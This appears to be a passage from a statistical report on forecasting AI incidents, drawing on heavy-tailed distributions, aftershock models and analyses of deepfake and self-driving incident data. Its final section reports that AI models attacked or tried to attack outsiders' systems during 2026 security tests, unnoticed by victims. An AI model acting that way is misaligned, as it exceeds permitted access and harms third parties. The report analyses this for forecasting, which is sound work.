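Data breaches have an even heavier tail. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the share of breaches exposing at least V people's identities falls as V^(−0.7 ± 0.1). Breaches at least ten times as large are therefore about a fifth as common. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports that the sample was 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008, and that the result held for businesses, schools, government bodies and medical institutions.

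Maillart and Sornette explain the tail by the sizes of the organisations that lose data. Under Zipf's law, the number of organisations above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. The largest possible loss grows roughly as the size to the power 1.3, so an organisation ten times as large can lose about 20 times as many identities. If every loss followed this rule, the share of breaches that lose more than V identities would fall as V^(−1/1.3), or V^(−0.77), which is within the error of the measured value. On this account, a breach can be larger because the database is larger, even if the hackers or careless employees behave no differently.

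When the exponent is below 1, the average breach size never settles, because every so often a much larger breach raises it. With an exponent of 0.7, the total number of exposed identities grows as time to the power 1/0.7, so a period twice as long produces about 2.7 times as many, even if breaches happen no more often. Record breaches are therefore poor evidence that the problem is getting worse. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), tested for a trend in a widely used public data set and found that breaches were neither larger nor more frequent than a decade earlier, as Berkeley Lab's *Is Your Digital Information More at Risk Today than 10 Years Ago?* reports. Maillart and Sornette had found strong growth in losses until July 2006 and a steadier period afterwards, which is easier to reconcile with the 2016 result than their conclusion that personal data were becoming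 less and less secure.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) found in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that the largest nuclear accidents were more severe than the distribution fitted to the others would predict. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the 173 other accidents combined. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by more than two-thirds, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Someone who followed only the ordinary accidents would have concluded that the industry was getting safer and would have underestimated the worst case. Two disasters are too few to establish the shape of the distribution at that extreme, as with the large earthquakes on a single fault, but they suggest that extrapolating from ordinary accidents is unsafe.

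### ERRORQUAKE and the errors of language models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) applied the Gutenberg–Richter law to language models. Wang asked 21 models with publicly available weights 10,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and finance. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented law or court case scores 4. Wang then estimated b for each model from its wrong answers, using a separate cut-off for each.

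This scale measures errors rather than the harm they cause, so an invented court case scores 4 whether a lawyer files it with a judge or a student disregards it. The scale also stops at 4, so no answer can score higher, however bad it is. A tail on such a scale can only mean that the number of answers falls slowly over the highest few scores.

A stretched exponential was the best fit for 13 models, a power law with a bend at the top for four, and a plain exponential for four. A pure power law was the best fit for none. This does not rule out the comparison with earthquakes, because the plain exponential is the right counterpart of the Gutenberg–Richter law if the error scores resemble magnitudes rather than energies. It is unknown whether they do, since nobody has shown that each half point multiplies anything by a constant factor.

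Wang's main claim is that models with the same error rate can differ in b, so that a larger share of one model's errors are severe. In the clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered about 59% of questions wrongly, but their b-values were 0.66 and 1.12, which should mean a much heavier tail for DeepSeek. Yet in the same results, from a subset of 4,000 questions, the two models had nearly the same rate of errors scored 3 or more, about 4,260 per million questions. Conversely, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-Next-80B both had a b-value of about 1.05, but Llama made 16 times as many errors scored 3 or more.

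The cut-offs explain much of this. In the results for all 10,000 questions, the fit starts at 0.5 for DeepSeek and at 2.5 for Ministral, so DeepSeek's b-value describes nearly all of its errors and Ministral's describes only its worst. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ministral's b-value on the smaller set was 0.53, lower than the 0.66 that Wang gives for DeepSeek.

The same problem affects the finding that larger models have heavier tails. Among 14 models of the conventional "dense" design, which use all their parameters for every word, the correlation between size and b was −0.56, but it was +0.84 with a fixed cut-off of 1.5 and +0.79 with one of 0.5. Wang interprets this to mean that larger models make fewer moderate errors relative to trivial ones, but that more of their worst errors are outright inventions. That may be true, but the estimator could produce part of the pattern. If a model's worst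 errors were spread evenly over scores of 3, 3.5 and 4, Wang's formula would still give a b of 0.58, while an even spread from 0.5 to 4 would give 0.22. A cut-off near the top of the scale therefore pushes b up, and five of the six models with a cut-off of 3 have fewer than ten billion parameters. Human scores gave an even stronger negative correlation, −0.86 across 11 models, which makes it unlikely that the automatic judges caused the pattern but does not rule out the cut-offs as a cause.

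#### From easy questions to hard ones

One of Wang's experiments resembles incident forecasting. Wang fitted b to each model's errors on easy questions, then used that value to forecast how many errors of 3 or more the model would make on hard ones. Wang set two standards for success in advance: a rank correlation of at least 0.75 between forecast and observed numbers, and forecasts within a factor of 1.5 for at least 65% of models.

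The forecasts missed both standards by a wide margin. The correlation was 0.44, so they ranked the models only weakly. Only four of the 21 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5, and the other 17 were all too low. They missed mainly because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and how many more could not be estimated from the easy questions. In the Gutenberg–Richter law, this difference is a change in a, the constant for the overall level of activity. The slope, b, stayed about the same on average, at 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, although it varied more for individual models.

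Incident forecasters could face the same difficulty. Suppose they estimate the ratio of minor to severe failures from customer-service chatbots, and companies then start using the same models to run power stations. Even if the ratio stayed the same, forecasters would need a new count of minor failures from the power stations.

Wang's ranking of models by b also depended heavily on the number of severity levels, which is a warning for anyone who uses incident databases. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the number the AI Incident Tracker uses, the correlation was 0.16. The automatic judges were also too severe. A person who reviewed 340 answers with a score of 2 found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

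### The argument from small failures to large ones

The case for extrapolating from minor AI failures to major ones depends on four premises.

1. Minor and major failures come from the same process.
2. Whatever makes a failure grow works in the same way at every size, so each step up in severity makes failures rarer by a constant factor.
3. The record contains practically all failures above some known size, on a scale whose steps have a fixed meaning.
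4. The process will not change during the period of the forecast.

If all four premises are true, the number of minor failures and the slope together give the rate of major ones. The third premise is about data, and AI incident databases do not yet satisfy it for most kinds of harm. The other three, which are about the world, have some support. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may praise a bad poem in one conversation and encourage a suicide in another. The flaw is the same, and the difference in harm comes from the person and the situation. Data breaches seem to work similarly, with the victim's size determining much of the damage. Even terrorist attacks, each with its own history, follow a surprisingly smooth curve worldwide. Clauset and Woodard call this a puzzle and take it as a sign that large attacks may not differ fundamentally from small ones.

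#### Different causes at different sizes

A smooth curve can still fit data that mix different kinds of events. International attacks make up about 12% of Clauset and Woodard's data, but they have a much heavier tail. Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer overall, but only about eight times rarer among international attacks. Fitting the international attacks alone gave a 48% chance of a 9/11-sized attack, while fitting all attacks together gave 35%. The full data include the international attacks, so the chance for all attacks can't be lower, and at least one of the estimates must be wrong. In the combined fit, the many domestic attacks pull down the estimate for the rarer international ones, which matter most. Chatbot mistakes could distort a forecast of robotaxi deaths in the same way if the two were fitted together.

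ERRORQUAKE offers some direct evidence on causes. Three people sorted 519 answers by type of mistake. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Among those scored 2 or more, 14% were failures to recall a fact and 39% were fabrications. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind as well as degree. But the scale defines scores of 3.5 and 4 as fabrication, so part of this result follows from the definition. A fairer test would have one group judge the consequences of each error and another group, unaware of those judgements, identify its cause.

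#### Capability thresholds

Some failures may be impossible until models reach a certain level of ability. A model that cannot find new flaws in servers cannot use one to break into another company, however many small mistakes it makes. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes this case mathematically. A system does no damage while a parameter, such as training compute, stays below a critical value. Above that value, the system jumps to a new state and can do very large damage. Perrier argues that the damage then has a heavy tail.

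In Perrier's worked example, the new state grows with the square root of the parameter's distance beyond the threshold, so the damage follows a power law only if the parameter itself has a heavy tail. Perrier uses no incident data and leaves open what the parameter would be. The model's behavior below the threshold matters more to a forecaster, because if the damage there is zero, there are no small failures to extrapolate from.

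One discussion of Clauset and Woodard's paper gives a historical example of the same difficulty. In 1864, a forecaster who relied only on the record would have expected no American president to be killed in office in the next forty years, but three were.

One reply is that models rarely gain abilities suddenly. They attempted simple intrusions before they managed difficult ones, and developers can count the attempts. But a forecast that uses those counts becomes a forecast of how fast models improve, which cannot be derived from a slope estimated from past incidents.

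#### Shared models

Thousands of products may run on one model, so a single flaw can make them all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one each year, and a year with more than 25 will practically never happen. If all the companies use the same model and a flaw disables either all of them or none, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 fail in one year out of every hundred, on average, and none fail in the other 99.

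Records from the quiet years don't help predict the bad one, so the second premise fails. The size of the event depends on how many customers share the model, not on a process that also regularly produces smaller events. In practice the two cases will mix, because companies use different versions, settings and safeguards. The models' market shares could help a forecaster estimate the size of an event, just as the sizes of organisations help explain the sizes of breaches. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* notes that insurers face a related problem with cyber-risks, which are heavy-tailed and dependent on one another. Pooling many such policies may fail to spread the risk.

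#### Safeguards that act on large events

Societies guard more against large failures than small ones. A company may ignore a hundred complaints about a chatbot but withdraw it after one death. A bank may let an AI agent make small payments freely but require a person to approve anything above $10,000. Such measures thin the tail of the severity distribution, so extrapolating from minor failures would overestimate the number of major ones. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge the same possibility for terrorism, where the rate of large attacks may fall faster than the rate of small ones. They add that their data already reflect past prevention efforts, since foiled attacks cause no deaths. A forecast from such data assumes that prevention will continue to work as well as before.

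Safeguards can also have the opposite effect. Developers can find and correct frequent small errors more easily than rare large ones because they have more examples of them. Minor incidents would then become less frequent while the number of major ones stayed the same, and a forecaster who kept the old slope would predict too few major incidents. The nuclear industry showed a similar pattern after Three Mile Island, with smaller typical accidents but a heavier tail.

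### Fitting a tail to AI incidents themselves

None of the work on AI described here fits a tail to the recorded harm from AI incidents. Wang scores answers to test questions, Perrier derives a tail from assumptions, and Giudici and colleagues summarise the tracker's five severity levels without estimating how often greater harm would occur. Fitting a tail would require recorded amounts of harm instead of levels, and rounded figures would need care. In a second terrorism database, Clauset and Woodard found unusually many round death tolls, such as 100 and 200, and the power law fitted the data poorly.

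Even a good list of AI incidents would support only a short extrapolation. In the terrorism data, 9/11 was about five and a half times as deadly as the next largest attack. Competent statisticians working from hundreds of attacks still put its probability anywhere from almost zero to 35%. The 2018 Boeing crash listed in the AI Incident Tracker killed 189 people. If that were the deadliest event in a catalogue of AI incidents, one that killed a thousand would be about as far beyond the data as 9/11 was.

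## How aftershock models describe clustering

The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the number of earthquakes of each size but not their timing, and earthquakes cluster in time. A large one sets off others, many of them within hours or days, and these aftershocks become less frequent over time. Seismologists have used much the same formula for this decline for more than a century, and have built it into models that forecast how the rate of earthquakes changes from day to day. Analysts have since fitted such models to price changes, bankruptcies and reports of pain. Outside seismology, and sometimes within it, the fitted models often indicate that one event triggered another when it did not.

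### The Omori–Utsu law

Omori found in 1894 that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. Utsu later added an exponent, which gives the Omori–Utsu law:

aftershocks per day = K / (t + c)^p

Here t is the time since the main shock in days, K sets the number of aftershocks, p sets how fast their rate decays, and c is a short delay before the decay begins.

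If p is 1 and c is negligible, the expected number of aftershocks between times t₁ and t₂ is K × ln(t₂/t₁). That is 0.69K between days 1 and 2 and 0.095K between days 10 and 11, so the earlier day has about seven times as many. Because the number depends only on the ratio of the two times, as many aftershocks are expected in days 10 to 100 as in days 1 to 10, and as many again in days 100 to 1,000. A sequence has no natural end, and Ogata notes that one can last more than a century before merging into the region's normal activity.

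Utsu, Ogata and Matsu'ura (1995) report in *The Centenary of the Omori Formula for a Decay Law* that p is usually between 0.9 and 1.5 and does not depend systematically on the size of the main shock. The earlier day would have six times as many aftershocks as the later one at p = 0.9, and twenty times as many at p = 1.5. The value of c is more controversial. Seismic networks miss many small aftershocks in the first hours, which makes the early rate look too low and c too large.

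### ETAS, term by term

The Omori–Utsu law describes one main shock and its aftershocks, but aftershocks have aftershocks of their own. In 1988 Ogata proposed a model in which every earthquake can trigger others, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence, or ETAS. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(M_i − Mc)) / (t − t_i + c)^p

The first term, μ, is the background rate, which counts earthquakes not triggered by earlier ones. The sum runs over all past earthquakes in the catalogue. Earthquake i occurred at time t_i with magnitude M_i, and its contribution fades according to the Omori–Utsu law. Larger earthquakes contribute more through the factor 10^(α(M_i − Mc)), where Mc is the completeness threshold and α sets how steeply the contribution grows with magnitude.

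*Impact of aseismic transients on seismicity parameter estimations* (Hainzl, Zakharova and Marsan, 2012) simulated earthquakes with typical values of K = 0.015, c = 0.01 days, p = 1.2 and α = 0.8 (1.84 in the paper's notation, which uses powers of e). With these values, an earthquake at the magnitude threshold directly triggers 0.19 others on average, one a unit larger triggers 1.2, and one four units larger triggers about 300. One day after the largest of these, the rate is higher by 23 earthquakes a day. The increase falls to 1.5 a day after ten days and 0.09 a day after a hundred.

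Small earthquakes still trigger more aftershocks in total than large ones, because there are so many more of them. At b = 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, but in this example each earthquake triggers only 6.3 times as many aftershocks.

ETAS is a type of self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Ross and Deutsch (2026) give the example of a group chat in *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data*. A message asking who wants to go to a restaurant is a background event, and the replies are triggered events.

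### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. In ETAS, this is an average over earthquakes of all magnitudes. A background event directly triggers n events on average, these trigger n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, the expected total, including the background event itself, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

At n = 0.8, the average cluster has five events, including the background event that started it. The long-run rate is therefore five times the background rate, and 80% of all events are triggered. Of the four aftershocks in the average cluster, the background event directly triggers only 0.8, and earlier aftershocks trigger the other 3.2. *Importance of direct and indirect triggered seismicity* shows that the share of aftershocks triggered indirectly also equals n.

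When n is high, small errors in it greatly change the average cluster size. If n could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the average cluster could have from 3.3 to 10 events. At n = 1 the average is infinite, and above 1 a single event can set off a cascade that never ends.

Published values of n for earthquakes vary by region. *ANADEF* (2026) gives 0.68 to 0.71 for earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more in the Zagros mountains. These figures depend on the magnitude threshold, because earthquakes too small for the catalogue also trigger others. An analyst who cannot see the trigger may mistake the triggered earthquake for a background event and so underestimate n.

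### What the model can forecast

After a large earthquake, ETAS gives a higher expected number of earthquakes for the following days, with a wide range around it. Even if every event triggered the same number of others on average, clusters would vary widely in size. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.8, for example, 45% of background events trigger nothing, although the average cluster has five events. The standard deviation of the cluster size is 10, twice the average. The spread is larger in ETAS because an aftershock may be big and trigger hundreds more. If magnitudes have no upper limit, the variance of the number of descendants is infinite, as *Power law distribution of seismic rates* notes.

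Forecasters therefore usually simulate many possible futures. *A Stochastic Model for Induced Seismicity at the Geothermal Systems* (Shcherbakov, 2024) describes a procedure that also allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The computer repeatedly draws a plausible set of parameters, simulates the forecast period, and records the number of earthquakes and the size of the largest. The resulting distribution gives, for example, the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.

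The model draws each earthquake's magnitude independently from the Gutenberg–Richter distribution, so past earthquakes don't help it forecast whether the next one will be large. At b = 1, an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more always has a 1% chance of reaching magnitude 5. A busy week is more dangerous only because it has more earthquakes. If it has a hundred of magnitude 3 or more instead of one, the chance that at least one reaches magnitude 5 rises from 1% to 63%. A self-exciting model of AI incidents with independent severities would likewise be unable to use past incidents to forecast whether the next one will be severe.

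### Outside causes that look like self-excitation

Events can also cluster because something outside the process changes the background rate. A model with a constant background rate will usually count this clustering as triggering.

A simple way to estimate n shows why. Count the events in equal periods that are long enough for most triggering to run its course. For a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean. For a self-exciting process, the variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − n)², so

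n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a database adds an average of 10 AI incidents a month for a year, then hires a second editor and averages 30 a month for the next year. No incident triggers another, so the true n is 0. The mean over both years is 20. The variance is about 120, of which 20 comes from chance and 100 from the jump between the two years. The formula gives n ≈ 0.59, so an analyst would conclude that earlier incidents triggered most of the later ones.

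#### Fluid injection

Between 1975 and 2008, Oklahoma had 40 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. *Modeling Earthquake Rate Changes in Oklahoma and Arkansas* (Llenos and Michael, 2013) fitted ETAS to those years and extended it to 2009–2011. The model's expected count for the later period was three, but 100 earthquakes occurred. In simulations with the old parameters, the chance of 15 or more was below 0.1%. Underground fluid injection connected with oil and gas production probably caused the increase.

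When Llenos and Michael fitted a single model to the whole period, they estimated a background rate of 0.001 earthquakes a day. This is lower than the rates they estimated by fitting the two parts separately, which were 0.003 before 2009 and 0.046 afterwards. These estimates are very uncertain, but we would expect an error in this direction if the single model fitted the jump in the background rate as triggering.

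The best model for 2009–2011 needed both a higher background rate and more aftershocks per earthquake. Llenos and Michael conclude that the triggering process changed. However, their model held the background rate constant within those three years. If injection was increasing during that time, some of the apparent rise in triggering could have been a rise in the background rate.

Hainzl and colleagues measured the error in simulations where they knew the true background. When the background varied and the fitted model held it constant, the estimated background was only about 20% of the true one. They then analysed two earthquake swarms in western Bohemia, from 2000 and 2008. Rising fluid or magma had probably driven both. Only 0.4% and 0.2% of the earthquakes appeared to be background events when the model held the background constant, compared with 11% and 19% when it let the background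 change over time.

Uneven activity in space has the same effect. Earthquakes concentrate along plate boundaries, so a model that spreads the background evenly over the map treats neighbouring earthquakes as parent and offspring. Nandan, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Is seismicity operating at a critical point?*, simulated a global catalogue with n = 0.45, fitted it with an even background, and got an estimate of 1.17. For the real global catalogue, the estimate fell from 1.15 to 0.45 once the background could vary from place to place. It fell from 1.00 to 0.79 in California and from about 1 to 0.61 in New Zealand.

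The best remedy is to measure the outside cause. At the Geysers, a geothermal field in California, operators inject water to produce steam, and inject more in winter. Shcherbakov replaced the constant μ with a background rate calculated from monthly injection volumes, in which the effect of each month's water fades gradually. Models with this kind of background fitted best of the four compared. Forecasting with such a model also requires an estimate of future injection. For AI incidents, the counterparts of injected water might be usage, press attention and major model releases.

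Analysts can try to filter out the effect of a cause that nobody has measured. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) estimates n from the original counts and again after removing economic cycles longer than a year, since a recession can bankrupt many firms without any of them bringing down another. But the filter may also remove real triggering, because a slow chain of bankruptcies can look like a recession in the counts.

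### The dispute over financial markets

The longest argument about this error concerns the stock market. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette fitted self-exciting models to price changes in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Here n is the share of price changes set off by earlier price changes rather than by outside news. Using periods of 10 to 30 minutes, they found that n had risen since 1998, reaching 0.7 to 0.8 in the years before the paper. They linked the rise to automated trading.

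Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the model to two months of data at a time and let the effect of each price change fade slowly, as in the Omori–Utsu law. They found n close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They thought the earlier estimates were lower because the shorter periods had cut off slow triggering. To test this, they simulated a market with n = 1 and analysed it in 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose over the years, much like the earlier result.

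Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that longer periods mix busy and quiet days. Daily activity could vary by a factor of two to five within two months. They simulated each trading day as a Poisson process with that day's actual average rate, so that no event triggered another. When they fitted the model to these data two months at a time, the estimated n was close to 1 for almost all of the 14 years. Much smaller differences in rate also inflated the estimate. When they joined two simulated series with n = 0.5, the estimate was 0.9 if their background rates differed by 40% and 1 if they differed by 60%.

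The wrong models passed the usual check on a fitted model. In this check, an analyst stretches time where the model gives a high rate and compresses it where the rate is low, so that the model expects one event per unit of the new time, and then tests whether the events look like a steady Poisson process. In Oklahoma, however, two of three such tests rejected the single model for the whole period, but the third did not, with a p-value of 0.98.

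Each side used a simulation to show that the other's method could have given the same result for a market with a different n, but neither simulation establishes n for the real market. Taken literally, n = 1 is hard to believe because it leaves no room for outside events, as Hardiman and colleagues' own equations imply. On 18 September 2007, trading surged immediately after the US Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75% when investors had expected 5%. The announcement explains that surge without a chain of earlier price changes.

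*Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) proves that very slow triggering cannot be reliably separated from outside arrivals in a finite record, even if the background is constant. An event triggered after a long delay looks just like one that nothing triggered. For triggering that fades with p = 1.2, Herrera-Marín's formula implies that halving the error of an estimate takes a record about 128 times as long in the worst case, compared with about four times as much data in ordinary problems.

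### How many events are needed

Strong triggering can be detected with fewer events than weak triggering. As a rough guide, 30 events are usually too few to tell a self-exciting process from a Poisson process, but a few hundred can be enough if the branching ratio n is above a half and the background rate is constant.

In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) simulated ten series from a Poisson process and ten from a self-exciting process with n = 0.57, each with 30 events. They fitted both models to every series, but the comparison was inconclusive for most single series. When they pooled the ten series of each type (300 events per type), it clearly favoured the correct model in both cases.

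They then applied the method to pain reports from 39 people with sickle cell disease. When they analysed each patient's record separately, the Poisson model fitted 28 of the records better, and only six gave confident support for self-excitation. When they pooled each record with similar ones, 29 gave confident support. That may overstate the evidence for self-excitation, because the fitted effect of one report on the next faded within 30 seconds to 6 minutes, so some of the apparent triggering could be patients logging the same episode more than once. Duplicate entries in an incident database would produce the same pattern.

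Weak triggering takes far more data to detect. Suppose an analyst has only monthly totals, each with at least several events, and triggering ends within days. The analyst would need roughly five years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level if n is 0.2, and more than twenty years if n is 0.1. Exact dates would help, but only if they show when the events happened rather than when they were reported.

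Measuring how triggering fades over time is harder than detecting that it occurs. According to *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), methods that assume no shape for the decay typically need about 100,000 events. Assuming a shape, such as the Omori–Utsu law, reduces the number needed but biases the estimate of n if the shape is wrong.

All these numbers depend on the background rate being constant or changing in a way the analyst knows. *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes* (2025) points out that a Poisson process whose rate rises and falls regularly also produces clusters of events, and that a short record may contain too few clusters to show that they recur regularly. The sample of self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database has 75 events over more than ten years, during which both mileage and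 press coverage changed. A self-exciting model fitted to those dates alone could give a high n even if no incident triggered another.

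## Whether AI incidents cluster after major releases

When an AI company releases a new model, it may reach thousands of products and millions of people within days. If the model has a flaw, or makes some kind of fraud easier, incidents should become more frequent soon afterwards. A forecaster who knew the usual size and length of that increase could raise the forecast on the day of release. However, recorded incidents can rise after a release for four different reasons:

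- The product has a new capability or a new flaw. A voice-cloning tool lets swindlers imitate a relative on the phone, for example.
- More people use it, so incidents increase even if it is as safe as its predecessor.
- Journalists and database editors pay more attention, so a larger share of incidents reaches the record.
- People imitate earlier incidents, as when a gang reads about a successful scam and tries it.

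### A rate with a term for each cause

Three of these causes change how many incidents occur. One can write the rate of incidents at time t as

rate(t) = μ × E(t) + Σ A_k × g(t − r_k) + Σ n × h(t − t_i)

The first term is the background rate of incidents, which equals exposure E(t) times μ, the number of incidents per unit of use. The second term adds incidents caused by new capabilities and flaws. Release k, on date r_k, adds A_k incidents in total, and the curve g spreads them over the following weeks or months. The third term adds incidents that imitate earlier ones. Each earlier incident, at time t_i, directly triggers n others on average, and h describes how soon they follow.

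Press attention affects how many incidents are recorded rather than how many occur. If a share q(t) of incidents reaches the database, the recorded rate is q(t) × rate(t), ignoring reporting delays.

Suppose (all figures invented) that a chatbot has 10 background incidents a month and each incident triggers an average of 0.2 others through imitation. The long-run total is 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5 a month, and if 20% of them reach the database, it records 2.5. A new version then increases use by 30%, which raises background incidents to 13 a month, and introduces a flaw that adds 3 more. Including imitation, the total is now 16/0.8 = 20 a month. Reporters are also more interested, and 30% of incidents now reach the database, or 6 a month. Recorded incidents have risen by 140%, actual incidents by 60%, and incidents per unit of use by only 23%.

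ETAS, the standard model of aftershocks, has a background term and a triggering term but none for releases. Treating a release as the main shock does not solve this, because a release is not an incident and has no severity from which to calculate the number of aftershocks. The company chooses the release date and often announces it in advance, so a forecaster can use it. There is also no reason to expect the steady decline of the Omori–Utsu law. Incidents may increase for months while people adopt the product, and may never fall back if anyone can download and keep it. If the model leaves releases out, incidents caused by a release will be counted as triggered by one another. The same error occurs when a model with a constant background counts earthquakes caused by fluid injection as aftershocks.

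An AI incident can also make later ones less likely, which ETAS does not allow because its triggering term cannot be negative. Abraham and colleagues note, for example, that Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of the 2018 crash in which one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

Usage figures would show whether incidents grew faster than use. If they did, details of the incidents could help identify the cause. If the new model introduced a flaw, the added incidents should involve that model and not older ones that people still use for the same tasks. If press attention increased, the database should also gain incidents from before the release. If people were imitating an earlier incident, the copies should appear after reports of it were published, which may be long after it happened.

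### The break in deepfake incidents

Abraham and colleagues looked for lasting shifts in the 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers substituted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They calculated an expected number of incidents for each month from these two quantities and a smooth time trend, then used an algorithm to detect abrupt shifts in the gap between the expected and actual numbers.

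The algorithm found one lasting upward break, in March 2022, and the adjusted level stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues write that the break coincided with the "mainstream release" of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

Roop and FaceFusion cannot have caused the break, because they appeared 14 and 17 months after it. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, Roop's public repository dates from 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues themselves connect Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023.

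The explanation still fails when the settings are changed. With stars that lose their value faster, the main break moves to February 2022. A more sensitive version of the algorithm finds upward breaks in October 2021 and January 2023. One robustness check puts the break in September 2021, even though its settings appear to be the same as the main analysis's, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. All of these dates are earlier than either program.

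The date is unstable because few incidents occurred around it. AIID recorded an average of 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, or about ten in fifteen months. From January 2023 to January 2025, the average was 6.7 a month. In the raw counts, most of the increase came in 2023. The earlier break depends on a handful of cases and on the adjustment for stars, searches and trend.

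That adjustment could also hide the effect of a release. Roop and FaceFusion are two of the eight programs whose stars make up the exposure measure. As they became popular, the model's expected number of incidents rose, so any incidents they caused would have looked normal. The adjustment is reasonable for testing whether deepfakes became more harmful than the spread of the tools would suggest, but measuring the effect of the tools themselves requires leaving their popularity out of the expected number.

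Other releases fit some of the dates better. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, the same month as one of the alternative breaks. The ElevenLabs match may be more than a coincidence. According to MIT, incidents involving systems that generate images, voices or video have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of those reported, as one would expect if better generators led to more misuse. But these are yearly figures from voluntary reports, too coarse to link the increase to any one product. Releases are also now so frequent that a researcher who starts from a break can nearly always find a release close to it.

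### Comparisons before and after an event

Abraham and colleagues also compared the months before and after chosen events. For self-driving cars, they compared the six months on each side of 17 events and found no statistically significant change after any of them. Three of the events were deployment milestones, such as the start of Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco in March 2022.

This is weak evidence that such milestones have no effect. AIID averaged about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, or about four every six months. If four occurred in the six months before a milestone, 13 would have to occur in the six months after it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and more after correcting for 17 comparisons.

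The deepfake comparisons covered 22 laws, platform policies and similar measures, but no product releases. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a TikTok policy of August 2020 significantly reduced the risk. They compared the three months before the policy with the three months after, at a time when AIID recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the six months would normally contain one or two incidents. It is hard to believe that so few cases could show the effect of a policy on one platform. The test also treats neighbouring months as independent, although the adjusted level drifts slowly and three quiet months in a row are common.

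They also considered fitting a self-exciting model, but decided the data were too sparse for reliable estimates. Their published figures allow a rough calculation with the formula n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance). The monthly number of self-driving incidents, dated by when they occurred, has a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, which gives n ≈ 0.09. With only 75 incidents, that is indistinguishable from zero. For deepfakes, the variance is 1.85 times what a Poisson process would produce, even after allowing for the trend, the stars and the searches, which gives n ≈ 0.26. The true figure may well be lower, because a smooth trend cannot follow the sudden jump of 2023 and the formula counts the remaining error as triggering.

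Elsewhere Abraham and colleagues say that the variance is 12 to 14 times the mean, evidently for news reports counted by month of publication. For that ratio, the same formula would give an n above 0.7. A single fatal crash produces dozens of articles, so reports cluster strongly even if incidents hardly cluster.

### The intrusions disclosed in the summer of 2026

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders' systems, or tried to, during security tests. Google made a similar disclosure in September. Counted by publication date, these incidents would look like a sudden wave of hacking by AI agents.

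| Organisation | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (the Hugging Face breach) | By mid-July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic, three incidents | The earliest in April | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given in the first reports | 5 August |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | 9 September |
| Google, three companies affected | May | September |

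The known dates of occurrence run from January to late July. They are too few, and several are too vague, to show whether the intrusions clustered, although the disclosures clearly did.

One disclosure led to the next. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI published its account on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and found three intrusions by the next day. Anthropic published them on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. It later reported that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it came across a set that the search had missed and found the January intrusion among them. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those in the other companies' cases.

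The victims would probably not have reported the intrusions themselves. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed anything when the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Without OpenAI's announcement, intrusions from January and April might never have entered any database.

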